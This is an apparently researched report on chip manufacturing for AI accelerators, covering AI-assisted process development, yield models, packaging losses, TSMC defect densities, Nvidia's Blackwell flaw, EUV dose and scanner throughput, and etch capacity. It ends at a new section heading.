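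Yanguas-Gil and Elam (2025), in *Surrogate models to optimize plasma assisted atomic layer deposition*, trained a small neural network to predict how long a plasma would need to coat a whole deep hole, based on two partial coatings. Its predictions were accurate to within about 10%. The required time ranged from about three to more than a thousand times the first exposure, so a good prediction could save many experiments. They trained the network on 20,000 simulated processes and tested it on 5,000 more, all from the same model of how the gas behaves. Real surfaces could behave in ways that this model leaves out.

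An AI agent has also written recipes for a real deposition tool. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked agents running Anthropic's Claude models to make a mirror from 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, with each pair 6.85 nm thick. Using the laboratory's existing calibration, the agent missed the target thickness by 20%. The error fell to 2.26% after one round of feedback from measurements and to 0.79%, or about 0.05 nm, after a second.

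This is good evidence that an agent can correct a recipe from real measurements, but the task was much simpler than developing an etch. The agent mainly had to work out how long to deposit each material in one chamber. People also amended its instructions seven times, including three times to add process knowledge missing from the calibration record. The team found 16 ways in which the interface between agent and machine could fail. In one, the software accepted a command but discarded it, so the agent treated a power supply as on when it was off.

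Companies publicly describe using AI in production mostly for monitoring and finding faults. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Powering Efficiency*, an industry speaker lists AI applications already in use, including defect detection, yield optimisation and calculating mask patterns for lithography. Lam Research's *How Virtual Twins and Machine Learning Optimize DRAM Yield*, from October 2026, promotes a digital twin, a computer model calibrated to a real process. Lam says that combining it with machine learning can identify systematic faults in DRAM with fewer test wafers. Lam sells this kind of software, so its account is weaker evidence than an independent comparison. Chipmakers may also use AI to develop recipes more than they disclose.

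Researchers are also working on virtual metrology, which estimates a wafer's measurements from sensor readings. It could give a fab estimates even for wafers it doesn't measure. But chamber drift and differences between tools can make a model inaccurate after training. Data are also scarce. *Can Semiconductor Virtual Metrology Work with an Off-the-Shelf Model?* (2026) uses six production datasets, the largest of which covers an etch and has 1,226 samples. Each sample contains readings from 53 sensors at 441 moments, or 23,373 readings in total. Because that is 19 times the number of samples, a model can easily find patterns that are only coincidences.

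### Which delays better search could remove

Better search methods can reduce the number of experiments, but each experiment still takes time. After an etch, engineers usually have to cut the sample and examine it with an electron microscope. They may also stop several etches partway to see how the shape develops. Oehrlein and colleagues say the results often arrive the next day, so engineers run four to ten experiments at a time. Researchers at Lam estimate that an instrument that could show a tiny hole forming in real time would cut the cost and time of experiments more than a hundredfold. Nobody has built one that works in production, so slow measurement is an engineering limit.

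A good recipe also has to work on full-size equipment. Early experiments typically use pieces about one-fiftieth the size of a wafer, in reactors about a tenth the size of production tools. For the hardest etches, reproducing the result from one chip across a full wafer can take more than a year. Engineers then have to reproduce it on many wafers and in many chambers. Models trained on earlier recipe transfers could shorten this work by predicting what needs to change, but engineers would still have to test full wafers to check the predictions at the edge.

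Electrical tests take longer because the wafer has to go through more steps before its circuits can carry a signal. Suppose a team needs 20 one-day rounds of etching experiments and then three 60-day rounds of electrical tests, for a total of 200 days. Halving the number of etching rounds would save ten days, or 5%, while avoiding one electrical round would save 60 days, or 30%. AI would therefore help most in this example if it could predict electrical failures from measurements made soon after the etch.

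Detecting rare faults requires large tests. If a fault affects one wafer in a thousand, a test of 100 wafers has about a 90% chance of missing it. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the fab would have to run about 3,000 wafers, which would occupy one chamber for about three weeks at ten minutes per wafer.

Using more chambers would shorten the test, but those chambers couldn't make chips for sale in the meantime. The Korean outlet Digital Today reports that this has made chipmakers reluctant to run tests on their own production equipment, so toolmakers increasingly have to process test wafers themselves. This delay comes from a business decision, and companies could reduce it by paying for more test equipment.

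## Yield: how small failures add up

A step that ruins one wafer in 1,000 has little effect on yield by itself, but a wafer goes through many steps. If each of 1,000 steps fails at that rate, only about 37% of wafers survive (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If each step ruins one wafer in 10,000, about 90% survive. To keep 95% of its wafers, a fab needs to limit failures to about one in 20,000 at each step.

Inspection prevents some of these losses. If a fab notices a badly printed resist pattern before etching, it can strip the resist and print again, but it can't put back a film it has etched away.

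### Line, die and package yield

Yield is the share of output that works, and chipmakers measure it at several points. Line yield is the share of wafers that get through the fab intact, die yield is the share of dies on those wafers that work, and package yield is the share of assembled packages that work. For a product with one die per package, *Chiplet Actuary* (Feng and Ma, 2022) multiplies these three yields and the yield of final testing. With a line yield of 95%, a die yield of 45% and a package yield of 98%, 42% of the dies started would become working products, before any losses in final testing.

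A fab's capacity is the number of wafers it can start each month, regardless of how many survive. Suppose a fab starts 10,000 wafers a month, all of them survive, and each holds 64 whole dies of 8 cm². At a die yield of 45% it gets 288,000 good dies, and at 55% it gets 352,000. To make the extra 64,000 dies at 45% yield, it would have to start about 2,200 more wafers a month, which takes factory space and tools. Raising the yield instead takes engineers who can find out why dies fail.

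### Defects and die area

The simplest model of die yield needs only the area of the die, A, and the defect density, D, which is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* derives it from a chip with n components, each with the same small chance p of being faulty, independently of the others. The chance that all of them work is (1 − p)ⁿ. When n is very large and p very small, this is almost exactly e^(−np). The average number of faults per chip, np, is the same as A × D, so:

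Y = e^(−AD)

Under the Poisson model, with 0.1 defects per cm², a 1 cm² die has 0.1 defects on average and yields 90%. An 8 cm² die has 0.8 defects on average and yields 45%.

A density of 0.1 fatal defects per cm² is already very low. A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 cm², so it would carry about 70 fatal defects. A 3 nm-class process has about 70 mask layers, so this averages about one fatal defect per layer across the entire wafer. Some of these defects are particles, and others are random printing failures in the EUV layers.

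### Why defects cluster

Defects tend to cluster. A scratch can cross several dies, a flake from a chamber wall can break into many particles, and an etch recipe that has drifted may spoil a whole ring of dies near the edge. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* calls the Poisson model's predictions for large chips badly pessimistic because the model assumes that defects are independent.

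The 64 large dies in the earlier example would have about 51 defects. If the defects were scattered at random, they would hit about 35 dies and leave 29 with none. If they were clustered, more of them would land on dies that were already defective, so more dies would have none.

The usual correction lets the defect density vary from place to place around its average, which gives the negative binomial model:

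Y = (1 + AD/α)^(−α)

The cluster parameter, α, is small when defects clump strongly. As it grows, the formula approaches the Poisson model. At 0.1 defects per cm², the results are:

| Die area | Poisson | α = 10 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| 2 cm² | 82% | 82% | 83% |
| 4 cm² | 67% | 68% | 71% |
| 8 cm² | 45% | 46% | 56% |

Clustering barely changes the yield of a small die but raises that of the large one by as much as 11 percentage points. Published models use different values of α. *Simultaneous Multi-die Floorplanning and Technology Assignment* (2025) quotes a value of 10 for a 7 nm process, which means almost no clustering. *Understanding Interactions Between Chip Architecture and Uncertainties in Semiconductor Supply and Demand* (2023) uses a model from the chip designer AMD with a value of 1. An outsider who knew the exact defect density of a process would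 therefore still be unsure of an accelerator's yield by about ten percentage points.

Some defects also land where they do no harm, such as in a gap between wires, so *CATCH* (2025), a cost model, multiplies the die's area by the fraction in which a defect would cause a fault. If that fraction were 75% and D included harmless defects, the Poisson yield of the 8 cm² die would rise from 45% to 55%.

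### Large dies and spare parts

Defects reduce yield more for accelerators than for most chips because accelerator dies are so large. At 0.1 defects per cm², the Poisson yield of an 858 mm² die, the largest a single exposure can print, is 42%. Feng and Ma estimate that defects account for more than half the manufacturing cost of an 800 mm² chip on a 5 nm process.

Designers recover much of this loss with spare units. An accelerator repeats the same arithmetic block many times, so a die with one broken block can still be useful if the maker switches that block off. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) calculates yield core by core, then counts the dies that spare cores would save.

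Suppose an 8 cm² die has 16 identical blocks of 0.4 cm² each, and 1.6 cm² of shared circuits that have no spares. At 0.1 defects per cm², the Poisson model gives each block a 96% chance of working. If the product needs all 16 blocks, the yield is 45%. If it needs only 15, the yield rises to 74%, and if it needs 14, to 83%. More spares would add little, because defects in the shared circuits ruin 15% of the dies anyway. In exchange for the higher yield, every accelerator sold uses one or two fewer blocks than the die contains.

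Another remedy is to divide the 8 cm² die into four 2 cm² dies, which raises the die yield from 45% to 82%. This helps only if the maker tests the dies before assembly, because four untested dies have a 45% chance (0.82⁴) of all working, the same as the single large die.

Feng and Ma allow 10% extra area for the links between dies, so each small die would measure 2.2 cm² and yield 80%. A working set of four would use 11 cm² of silicon, compared with almost 18 cm² for one working large die. Feng and Ma also found that dividing a chip further, from three dies to five, saved little more.

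Rubin has two dies, each close to the exposure limit. The second die adds silicon but doesn't make either die easier to manufacture, so Rubin's output depends heavily on spare units.

### Many parts in one package

Losses multiply again in packaging. A Rubin package contains two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. If each of these ten parts has a 99% chance of being good and correctly attached, 90% of packages work. For 98% of packages to work, each part needs a 99.8% chance.

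A packaging failure is expensive because it wastes parts that have already passed their tests. One bad connection can waste two logic dies and eight HBM stacks that all worked. Feng and Ma count these wasted dies as a separate cost.

The stacks have their own yield. If each of the twelve memory dies in a stack had a 99% chance of working and bonding properly, 89% of stacks would work. The memory maker can test a stack before shipping it, so a bad stack wastes twelve memory dies rather than a whole accelerator. A stack can also fail by being too slow. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, published by SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimate that memory makers have trouble reaching the speed Nvidia wants for HBM4, about 11 gigabits per second per connection, at an acceptable yield.

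Spare parts can raise yield here too. Grunewald and Phenicie note that most versions of the H100 ship with only five of their six HBM stacks enabled. If each stack had a 98% chance of working, all six would work in 89% of packages, but at least five would work in more than 99%.

TSMC reports high packaging yields. In May 2026, one of its vice presidents said that yield had passed 98% for its largest CoWoS package in production, which has an area of 5.5 full exposures (Chang and Chao, 2026, *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium*). *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (TrendForce, 2026) reports that yield had reached 99% for some products by August. These are the company's own claims, but they cover several customers' products in volume production.

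Chang and Chao also mention reports that EMIB-T, a competing method from Intel, has a yield of about 90%. To ship 72,000 Rubin accelerators a month, a packager with a 98% yield would lose about 1,500 packages a month. At 90%, it would lose 8,000, containing 16,000 logic dies and 64,000 HBM stacks. DIGITIMES reported in September 2026 that Google was considering CoWoS as a backup for an accelerator due in 2027 because EMIB-T yields were lagging.

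Larger packages will be harder to make. TSMC (2026) plans one for 2028 with about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks. If each of 30 parts had a 99.8% yield, the package yield would be 94%.

### Defect densities at TSMC

The best absolute figure from TSMC is old. Three quarters after volume production of its N7 process began, the company reported 0.09 defects per cm², according to AnandTech's *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*. At that density, an 8 cm² die would yield 49% to 58%, depending on how much the defects cluster and not counting dies saved by spare units. For an earlier stage of 7 nm production, Feng and Ma use an estimate of 0.13 defects per cm², which gives a yield of 35% for the same die in the Poisson model.

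The public evidence on N3 and N2 mostly compares one process with another. In April 2025, two quarters before N2 entered mass production, TSMC said N2's defect density was lower than that of N3, N5 and N7 at the same stage. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* reproduces TSMC's chart without absolute numbers and credits the redrawing to an AI image generator, so the exact shapes of the curves are unreliable. TVBS later quoted a TSMC executive saying that N2 was in mass production and still ahead of where N3 had been.

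N2's result is impressive because it compared well with N5 and N7 as well as N3, despite using a new type of transistor. N3 alone is a fairly easy process to beat. Chiam and colleagues say N3's first version had yield problems, and that customers adopted it more widely only after TSMC relaxed the design in N3E.

Yield rises as a process matures because each wafer gives engineers more failures to learn from. TSMC attributes the speed of this learning mainly to production volume and product variety. Different designs contain different patterns, and one may expose a weakness that the others don't. Wang (2026), in *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm*, reports that customers have sent TSMC four times as many finished N2 designs as they had for N3 at the same stage. That should speed up the learning, though a design produces no yield data until the fab runs wafers for it.

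Large dies gain the most from this learning. If the defect density falls from 0.3 to 0.1 per cm², the Poisson yield of a 1 cm² die rises from 74% to 90%, while that of an 8 cm² die rises from 9% to 45%. A phone chip can therefore be profitable on a young process whose yield would be too low for a profitable accelerator. N3 followed this pattern, with phones and PCs driving early demand from 2023 and the main accelerator families moving to it in 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, N3 brought in 30% of TSMC's wafer revenue and N2 brought in 3%, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

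Yield percentages in the news mean little without the die size. Chang and Chao cite reports that Samsung's 2 nm yield is in the mid-50s. A 55% yield implies 0.6 defects per cm² for a 1 cm² die but 0.07 for an 8 cm² die, which would be excellent.

Yield figures from test chips have the same problem. TSMC said in July 2026 that a test memory on A14, the process it plans to follow N2 with in 2028, was yielding close to 90%. If that memory covered 0.1 cm², the defect density would be about 1 per cm², and under the Poisson model fewer than one in 4,000 dies of 8 cm² would work. TSMC has two years to lower the defect density, and real products would have spare units, but a high yield on a test memory doesn't mean a process is ready for accelerators.

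### Nvidia's Blackwell in 2024

Defect density describes random faults. A systematic fault, such as a flaw in the design, can damage a large share of dies even in a clean fab. Nvidia had a fault of this kind with Blackwell, the generation before Rubin.

Nvidia unveiled Blackwell in March 2024 and said it would ship in the second quarter. In August, *Nvidia’s upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more* (Wong, 2024) relayed a report that design flaws had delayed the chip. Later that month, Nvidia confirmed that it had changed the chip's mask "to improve production yield" (The Next Platform, *Nvidia Says “Blackwell” GPU Issues Are Fixed, Ramp Starts In Fiscal Q4*). The chip's functions stayed the same. In October, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the chip had worked but that the flaw had made its yield low, and he called the flaw "100% Nvidia's fault" (TechCentral,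 *Nvidia Blackwell design flaw fixed with TSMC help*).

Accounts of the cause differ. Capacity's *Blackwell GPU flaw '100% Nvidia's fault,' says CEO Jensen Huang* traces the flaw to the processor die and reports that TSMC discovered it late in production. TechPowerUp mentions reports of a mismatch involving the package, which used a newer version of CoWoS. Both accounts could be true, since a flaw in a die may cause problems only once the die is joined to other parts.

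The length of the delay is also debatable. Nvidia shipped samples in its second fiscal quarter and scheduled the production ramp for its fourth, which began in late October. That schedule fits the reported delay of about three months, but Fortune (2024) points out that the ramp was still within the second half of the year, as Nvidia had previously planned. In the meantime, Nvidia made some of what it called "low-yielding Blackwell material" to meet demand, which reduced its profit margin.

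## Exposure speed: why EUV lithography is slow

Some of the defects that lower yield are random printing failures in the EUV layers. A fab can reduce these failures by exposing each wafer to more light, but its EUV machines, called scanners, then process fewer wafers an hour. Patel puts the price of a scanner at $300–400 million, so making up for the lost speed by buying more of them is expensive.

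### From tin droplets to the wafer

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so a scanner works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors instead of lenses. heise online's *EUV Lithography* describes how current machines make the light:

1. A generator sends 50,000 droplets of tin a second into a vacuum chamber.
2. A laser pulse flattens each droplet into a pancake shape.
3. A stronger pulse heats the tin into a plasma, which gives off light at 13.5 nm.
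4. A large mirror collects the light, and further mirrors direct it to the mask and then to the wafer.

The mask is also a mirror, with the pattern on its surface.

The mirrors consist of many thin layers of molybdenum and silicon. Each mirror reflects 68–70% of the light, according to *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas* (Polek, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?* (Shintake, 2024) assumes a more cautious 65% and counts ten mirrors, not including the mask. Only 1.3% of the light would get through all ten at 65% per mirror (0.65¹⁰), or 2.8% at 70%.

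The lasers deliver up to 40,000 watts, and the strongest source in use turns this into 600 watts of EUV light. Shintake estimates that about 8 watts of that would reach the wafer, before subtracting what the mask absorbs. ASML doesn't publish the real figure.

A scanner with fewer mirrors would lose less light. Shintake proposes one with four mirrors in total, which would pass 18% of the light. But it would resolve lines only down to 24 nm wide, compared with 13 nm for today's standard scanners, so it couldn't print the finest layers.

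A scanner exposes the wafer through a narrow slit. The mask and wafer move in opposite directions, so the slit sweeps the whole pattern across one rectangle of the wafer before the machine moves on to the next. The optics shrink the pattern fourfold, so the mask must travel four times as fast as the wafer. Patel recalls accelerations of around nine times gravity.

A wafer has room for about 82 full-size rectangles by area. At 220 wafers an hour, the scanner has 16 seconds per wafer, or 0.2 seconds per rectangle, including the time to move between them.

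The scanner also contributes to overlay error, the misalignment between layers. *ASML's high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools* (van Gerven) gives this contribution as 0.9 nm for ASML's NXE:3800E, down from 1.1 nm for the previous model. The total tolerance of about 3 nm also has to cover distortions from the steps between the two exposures.

### Dose and photon noise

Dose is the light energy that reaches each unit of area on the wafer, usually in millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²). The energy arrives as photons, and a photon's energy depends on its wavelength:

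energy in electronvolts = 1,240 ÷ wavelength in nanometres

A 13.5 nm EUV photon carries 92 eV and a 193 nm DUV photon carries 6.4 eV, so the same dose of EUV light contains about one-fourteenth as many photons. At 30 mJ/cm², about 20 EUV photons land on each square nanometre, compared with about 290 DUV photons.

Photons land at random. If a spot absorbs N photons on average, the actual number typically varies by √N, so the variation as a share of the average is 1/√N. With 100 photons it is 10%, and with 10,000 it is 1%.

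Only absorbed photons change the resist. Chen's *Resist Loss Model for the EUV Stochastic Defectivity Cliffs* gives an absorption rate that implies a 30 nm film of conventional resist absorbs about 14% of EUV light. At a dose of 30 mJ/cm², a 5 nm by 5 nm patch would absorb about 71 photons, with a typical variation of 12%.

This variation makes the edges of printed lines rough. Light fades gradually at the edge of a line, and the resist dissolves where the light exceeds a certain level. If the light fades by 5% per nanometre, a 12% variation moves the edge by more than 2 nm in places, which is a serious error when the line is only 13 nm wide.

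Larger variations cause failures. imec lists small bridges between lines, broken lines, and contact holes that are missing or merge with their neighbours. These failures are rare, but a chip has so many features that even a tiny failure rate matters. Shintake says large-scale production of logic chips requires fewer than three contact failures in 100 billion. Each Rubin die has 168 billion transistors, so even with only one contact per transistor, that limit would allow about five failures per die. An accelerator would need an even lower rate, or spare circuits to compensate.

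A contact 22 nm across absorbs about 1,080 photons at 30 mJ/cm², and this number typically varies by 3%. In a normal distribution, a failure rate of three in 100 billion corresponds to a shortfall of about 6.5 times the typical variation. To meet Shintake's limit, the contact therefore has to print correctly even with 20% less light than average. A contact half as wide absorbs a quarter as many photons, so the typical variation doubles and the contact has to tolerate a shortfall of 40%.

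### More light, fewer wafers

A fab can raise the dose by using a stronger source or by scanning more slowly. An analysis on the industry site SemiWiki gives the throughput of an older scanner, the NXE:3400C with a 300-watt source: 140 wafers an hour at 30 mJ/cm² and 100 at 53 mJ/cm². The higher dose adds about 10 seconds per wafer. These two figures fit a simple formula:

seconds per wafer = fixed time + 134 × dose ÷ source power

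For this scanner, the fixed time is 12.3 seconds, mostly spent on movements that take equally long at any dose. The formula also comes close to other estimates on SemiWiki. At 80 mJ/cm² with a 375-watt source, it predicts 88 wafers an hour, and SemiWiki gives 80. At 100 mJ/cm² with 500 watts, it predicts 92, and SemiWiki gives a throughput below 100 wafers an hour for doses above 100 mJ/cm².

The table applies the formula to the 300-watt scanner and shows the photon noise in a 5 nm square of resist.

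| Dose (mJ/cm²) | Photons absorbed | Typical variation | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 71 | 12% | 140 |
| 60 | 142 | 8% | 92 |
| 90 | 213 | 7% | 69 |
| 120 | 284 | 6% | 55 |

Halving the noise takes four times the dose and reduces throughput by about 60%.

Too high a dose can make neighbouring features merge, so each pattern has a range of acceptable doses. The electrons released by each absorbed photon drive much of the chemistry in the resist, and their number varies too. In a model described on SemiWiki, this variation in electron number is the main source of noise at high doses.

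A resist that absorbs more light would reduce photon noise without slowing the scanner. By Chen's figures, metal-oxide resists absorb about four times as much light per nanometre as conventional ones. A 20 nm metal-oxide film would absorb a third of the light, more than twice as much as a 30 nm conventional film. But Semiconductor Engineering notes that metal-oxide resists are sensitive to process conditions, and that traditional versions can need higher doses. It also quotes an industry researcher who says developers often improve two of a resist's three main properties (resolution, roughness and sensitivity) while neglecting the third.

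### Why 220 wafers an hour can become 75

ASML rates the NXE:3800E at over 220 wafers an hour, but Patel assumes about 75 in real use, with the machine running 90% of the time. One reason for the gap is that the rating, given in ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E*, is for a dose of 30 mJ/cm², while small features often need more. Chen's *Explaining ppm-level Stochastic Defectivity in a 3nm Via EUV Lithography Process* models a layer of 22 nm contacts with a dose of 89 mJ/cm².

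At 80 mJ/cm², the formula gives 120 to 130 wafers an hour for the NXE:3800E, depending on whether its source delivers 500 or 600 watts. For the older 300-watt scanner, it gives 75, the number Patel uses. His figure is therefore plausible for older scanners on demanding layers, but looks low for new ones and for layers with larger features, which need less light.

Chen (2026), in *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026*, derives an even lower figure from a large scanner order by the memory maker SK hynix. He assumes that 20 of the roughly 40 scanners will together expose five layers on 100,000 wafers a month. If each scanner ran 80% of the time, it would process about 43 wafers an hour, and Chen infers that the real rate is below 50.

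This is weak evidence because the order doesn't show which factory or product each scanner is for. If only ten were meant for those wafers, the same calculation would give 87 wafers an hour. A company may also buy scanners for a later expansion.

Patel says he ignores throughput improvements to keep his calculation simple. That choice matters more in a 2030 forecast than in a 2026 estimate, because ASML expects its machines to become much faster.

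### A 1,000-watt source

ASML has demonstrated a 1,000-watt EUV light source, compared with 600 watts for its strongest current one. According to heise online, the new source uses 100,000 tin droplets a second and hits each with three laser pulses, two to shape it and one to heat it. ASML expects scanners with this source to expose 330 wafers an hour by 2030.

The gain should be larger at high doses, where exposure takes up more of the scanner's time. If the 330 figure also assumes 30 mJ/cm², the formula gives about 200 wafers an hour at 80 mJ/cm². That is 55–70% more than the NXE:3800E at the same dose, compared with 50% more at the rated dose.

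ASML told heise online that the tests were a research milestone, not a commercial one. The rest of the scanner has to withstand the stronger light and move the masks faster, and ASML can't yet say whether it will be able to upgrade existing machines. *ASML Dilemma* (Patel, Koch and Graphein, 2023) warned that sources above 600 watts might wear out the mirrors and masks too quickly. The tests show that the source works, but not how long the optics would last.

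ASML sees a path to 1,500 watts for its EUV light source and no fundamental reason why 2,000 watts would be impossible. *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026) reports an eventual target of 400–500 wafers an hour.

Other researchers are trying to get more EUV light from each laser pulse. Polek and colleagues used a weak pulse to blow tin off a thin foil and then heated the cloud with a second pulse. The less dense tin reabsorbed less of its own light, and the same laser energy produced up to 35% more EUV light than when it heated the foil directly. But production scanners already shape their droplets before heating them, so this method may help them much less.

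### High-NA scanners

The smallest feature a scanner can print is proportional to the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture (NA), which measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather. ASML's newest scanners raise the NA from 0.33 to 0.55, which reduces the smallest line width from about 13 nm to 8 nm.

With the wider cone, the image stays sharp over only about a third of the previous depth, so the resist has to be thinner. The wider cone also limits High-NA scanners to exposing half the usual area at once, about 429 mm². A Rubin die of around 800 mm² would need two exposures joined precisely in the middle.

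In September 2026, ASML said its high-NA scanners had exposed more than 1.35 million wafers and that ten were running at four customers, according to IT之家's *ASML：High NA EUV累计曝光超135万片晶圆，10台客户系统投运* (2026). The production model handles 135 wafers an hour, which ASML plans to raise to more than 180. The machines were available 84% of the time. At 135 wafers an hour and that availability, one scanner would take about 16 months to expose 1.35 million wafers, so total use is still small. Intel accounts for about three-quarters of that total, according to Amir's *Intel says it has already passed a million High-NA EUV wafers* (2026).

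Intel already uses high-NA for some laptop chips. Nellis reports in *ASML to work with major chipmakers to use latest tools* that TSMC plans to use it in high-volume production from 2030, and that Samsung and SK hynix aim to use it for DRAM by 2028. ASML wants to introduce larger masks that would let these scanners print full-size accelerator dies, but doesn't expect them to be ready for high-volume production until 2033. Before 2030, high-NA is therefore more likely to help with the memory in accelerators than with their large logic dies.

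Chipmakers can also print fine patterns by exposing a layer twice with an ordinary EUV scanner. Patel, Koch and Graphein calculated that this would cost less than one high-NA exposure until around 2030, because each of the two exposures prints larger features and needs a much lower dose. By the throughput formula, two exposures at 30 mJ/cm² on an ordinary scanner take about as long as one at 90. The fab also has to pay for a second mask and more etching. According to SemiAnalysis, Intel prefers high-NA for its planned 14A process but has said that ordinary EUV would be enough.

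### Replacing exposures with etching

Multiple patterning uses several steps to print one fine pattern. Chipmakers developed it for DUV scanners, which are fast but can't print features as small as EUV scanners can. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* describes a DUV scanner that exposes 330 wafers an hour with a resolution of 38 nm. The finest lines it can print in one exposure therefore repeat every 76 nm, while the tightest wires in TSMC's N3E repeat every 23 nm.

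The simplest method is to print every second line, etch those lines into a hard mask, apply new resist and print the lines in between. This takes two exposures, and any overlay error makes the gaps uneven. If the second set of lines is 3 nm off, gaps meant to be 12 nm wide alternate between 9 and 15 nm.

Self-aligned double patterning avoids this problem by using deposition and etching to double the number of lines:

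1. The fab prints lines that repeat every 76 nm and etches them into a temporary film.
2. It deposits an even coating over the lines, including their sides.
3. A directional etch removes the coating from the flat surfaces but leaves it on the sides.
4. A selective etch removes the original lines, leaving two thin walls where each line stood.
5. Another etch transfers the pattern of walls into the layer below.

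The walls repeat every 38 nm. A second round produces lines every 19 nm, finer than the wires in N3E, from one DUV exposure. The coating's thickness sets the width of the lines, so any unevenness in the coating changes their width or spacing.

The method makes long parallel lines, but a circuit needs lines of particular lengths, so the fab has to cut them with further exposures and etches. Complicated wiring may need several cutting masks. Each added step takes time and can cause defects. EUV replaced many of these sequences with a single exposure, but chipmakers without EUV, including those in China, still depend on the multi-step sequences.

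Etching can also replace some EUV exposures. EUV light often can't print a small enough gap between two wires that lie end to end, so the fab may need a second EUV mask to cut the gap. Instead, the fab can print the openings for the wires too short and then lengthen them with an angled ion beam. The ions travel along the openings and strike their ends, but mostly miss the long side walls. If two openings start 30 nm apart and each grows by 7 nm towards the other, the gap shrinks to 16 nm without the wires getting wider. Applied Materials introduced a tool for this, called Sculpta, in 2023.

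Replacing one of the 20 EUV exposures on a 3 nm-class wafer would let the same scanners handle about 5% more wafers. The fab would need another etching tool and a process that lengthens every opening by the same amount, but it would save an EUV mask and the steps that go with it.

### Why thin resist makes etching harder

EUV resist has to be thin because tall, narrow lines fall over and because the image is sharp only over a short depth. But a thinner resist leaves less material to protect the film during etching. Suppose at least 10 nm of resist must survive a 60 nm etch. A 30 nm resist would require a selectivity of 3:1, and a 20 nm resist would require 6:1. Etching a 10 nm hard mask first would require only 1:1 with the 20 nm resist, but it adds another deposition and etch. Fabs are also thinning the layer directly under the resist, from 25–30 nm to as little as 1–10 nm, according to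 Semiconductor Engineering.

Thin resist also makes the printed pattern noisier because it absorbs fewer photons. Doubling the thickness from 30 to 60 nm would increase absorption from 14% to 26% and reduce the noise by about a quarter, but it would make a 13 nm wide line almost five times as tall as it is wide.

The etch can copy rough resist edges into the film below, and weak spots in the resist may wear through before the etch finishes. In SPIE's *Plasma etch challenges for next-generation semiconductor manufacturing*, engineers at Tokyo Electron describe balancing ion energy against the flow of gas that forms a protective film. The best settings improved both selectivity and roughness. If an etch can smooth the edges reliably, a fab may be able to use a lower dose and expose more wafers an hour. But smoothing can't restore a contact that never printed, so the risk of missing features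 still limits how far the fab can lower the dose.

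## Etch rate, tool throughput and cycle time

A scanner that exposes more wafers an hour doesn't necessarily give the factory more finished wafers. "Speed" in chipmaking can mean four different things:

| Speed | Unit | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Etch rate | Nanometres per minute | How fast a plasma removes material |
| Throughput | Wafers per hour | How many wafers one tool processes |
| Cycle time | Weeks | How long one wafer takes from entering the factory to leaving it |
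| Output | Wafers per month | How many finished wafers leave the factory |

Suppose an etch removes 100 nm of film at 100 nm per minute, and the chamber needs another two minutes per wafer for loading, pumping and changing gases. Each wafer occupies the chamber for three minutes, so throughput is 20 wafers an hour. Doubling the etch rate saves only half a minute and raises throughput to 24.

Faster etching may not raise output. If the scanners can print enough layers for only 100,000 wafers a month, it leaves the etch chambers idle more often. Buying more scanners would raise output without making any tool faster.

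A slower tool can shorten cycle time. EUV scanners process fewer wafers an hour than DUV scanners, but one EUV exposure can replace several rounds of DUV printing and etching, along with the waiting between them. In *Battling Fab Cycle Times* (Semiconductor Engineering, 2017), an ASML director predicted that EUV would shorten the cycle time at 7 nm by at least a month.

### Does slow etching limit output?

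Consider a production line that makes 100,000 wafers a month. That is about a twelfth of the world's advanced capacity in 2026, which the industry association SEMI forecast at 1.16 million wafers a month. Suppose each wafer needs 100 etches of three minutes each, and the chambers are in working order 85% of the time. In a 30-day month of 43,200 minutes, the line needs:

100,000 × 100 × 3 ÷ (43,200 × 0.85) ≈ 817 etch chambers

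For EUV, Patel assumes 20 exposures per wafer, 75 wafers an hour and 90% uptime. In a month of 720 hours, the same line needs:

100,000 × 20 ÷ (75 × 720 × 0.9) ≈ 41 scanners

The scanner count depends heavily on the assumed throughput. At 125 wafers an hour, roughly what a new scanner might manage at a high dose, the line would need 25 scanners. At the 43 wafers an hour that Chen inferred from the SK hynix order, with 80% uptime, it would need about 80.

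The etching figures are illustrative because chipmakers don't publish theirs. A list from the University of California, Berkeley, gives 40 etch machines for a theoretical fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month. At that ratio, a fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month would have 80 machines, or 320 chambers at four per machine. That is enough for about 39 three-minute etches per wafer, which would suit an older, simpler process. According to Semiconductor Engineering, multiple patterning doubled the number of deposition, etching and cleaning steps between the 16/14 nm and 7 nm generations.

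Even a very slow etch can keep up if the fab has enough chambers. Etching the deep holes described earlier takes 40 to 50 minutes per wafer, so one chamber handles little more than one wafer an hour, but about 120 chambers could perform that step on 100,000 wafers a month. Similarly, adding 150 seconds of atomic layer etching to each of ten of the 100 etches would require about 70 more chambers, an increase of 8%.

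INFICON's *FabTime Newsletter* (2025) puts the price of cheaper, older tools at $5–10 million. If a four-chamber etch machine cost $10 million, 817 chambers would cost about $2 billion, compared with $12–16 billion for 41 scanners at Patel's prices. Doubling the length of every etch would add another $2 billion, or about $340 per wafer over five years of production, not counting floor space, power and maintenance.

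Slower etching therefore makes wafers more expensive and increases demand for etch tools, but it doesn't put a fixed limit on output. It can limit output temporarily if toolmakers have a backlog or the fab has no room for more machines.

### Why a wafer takes months

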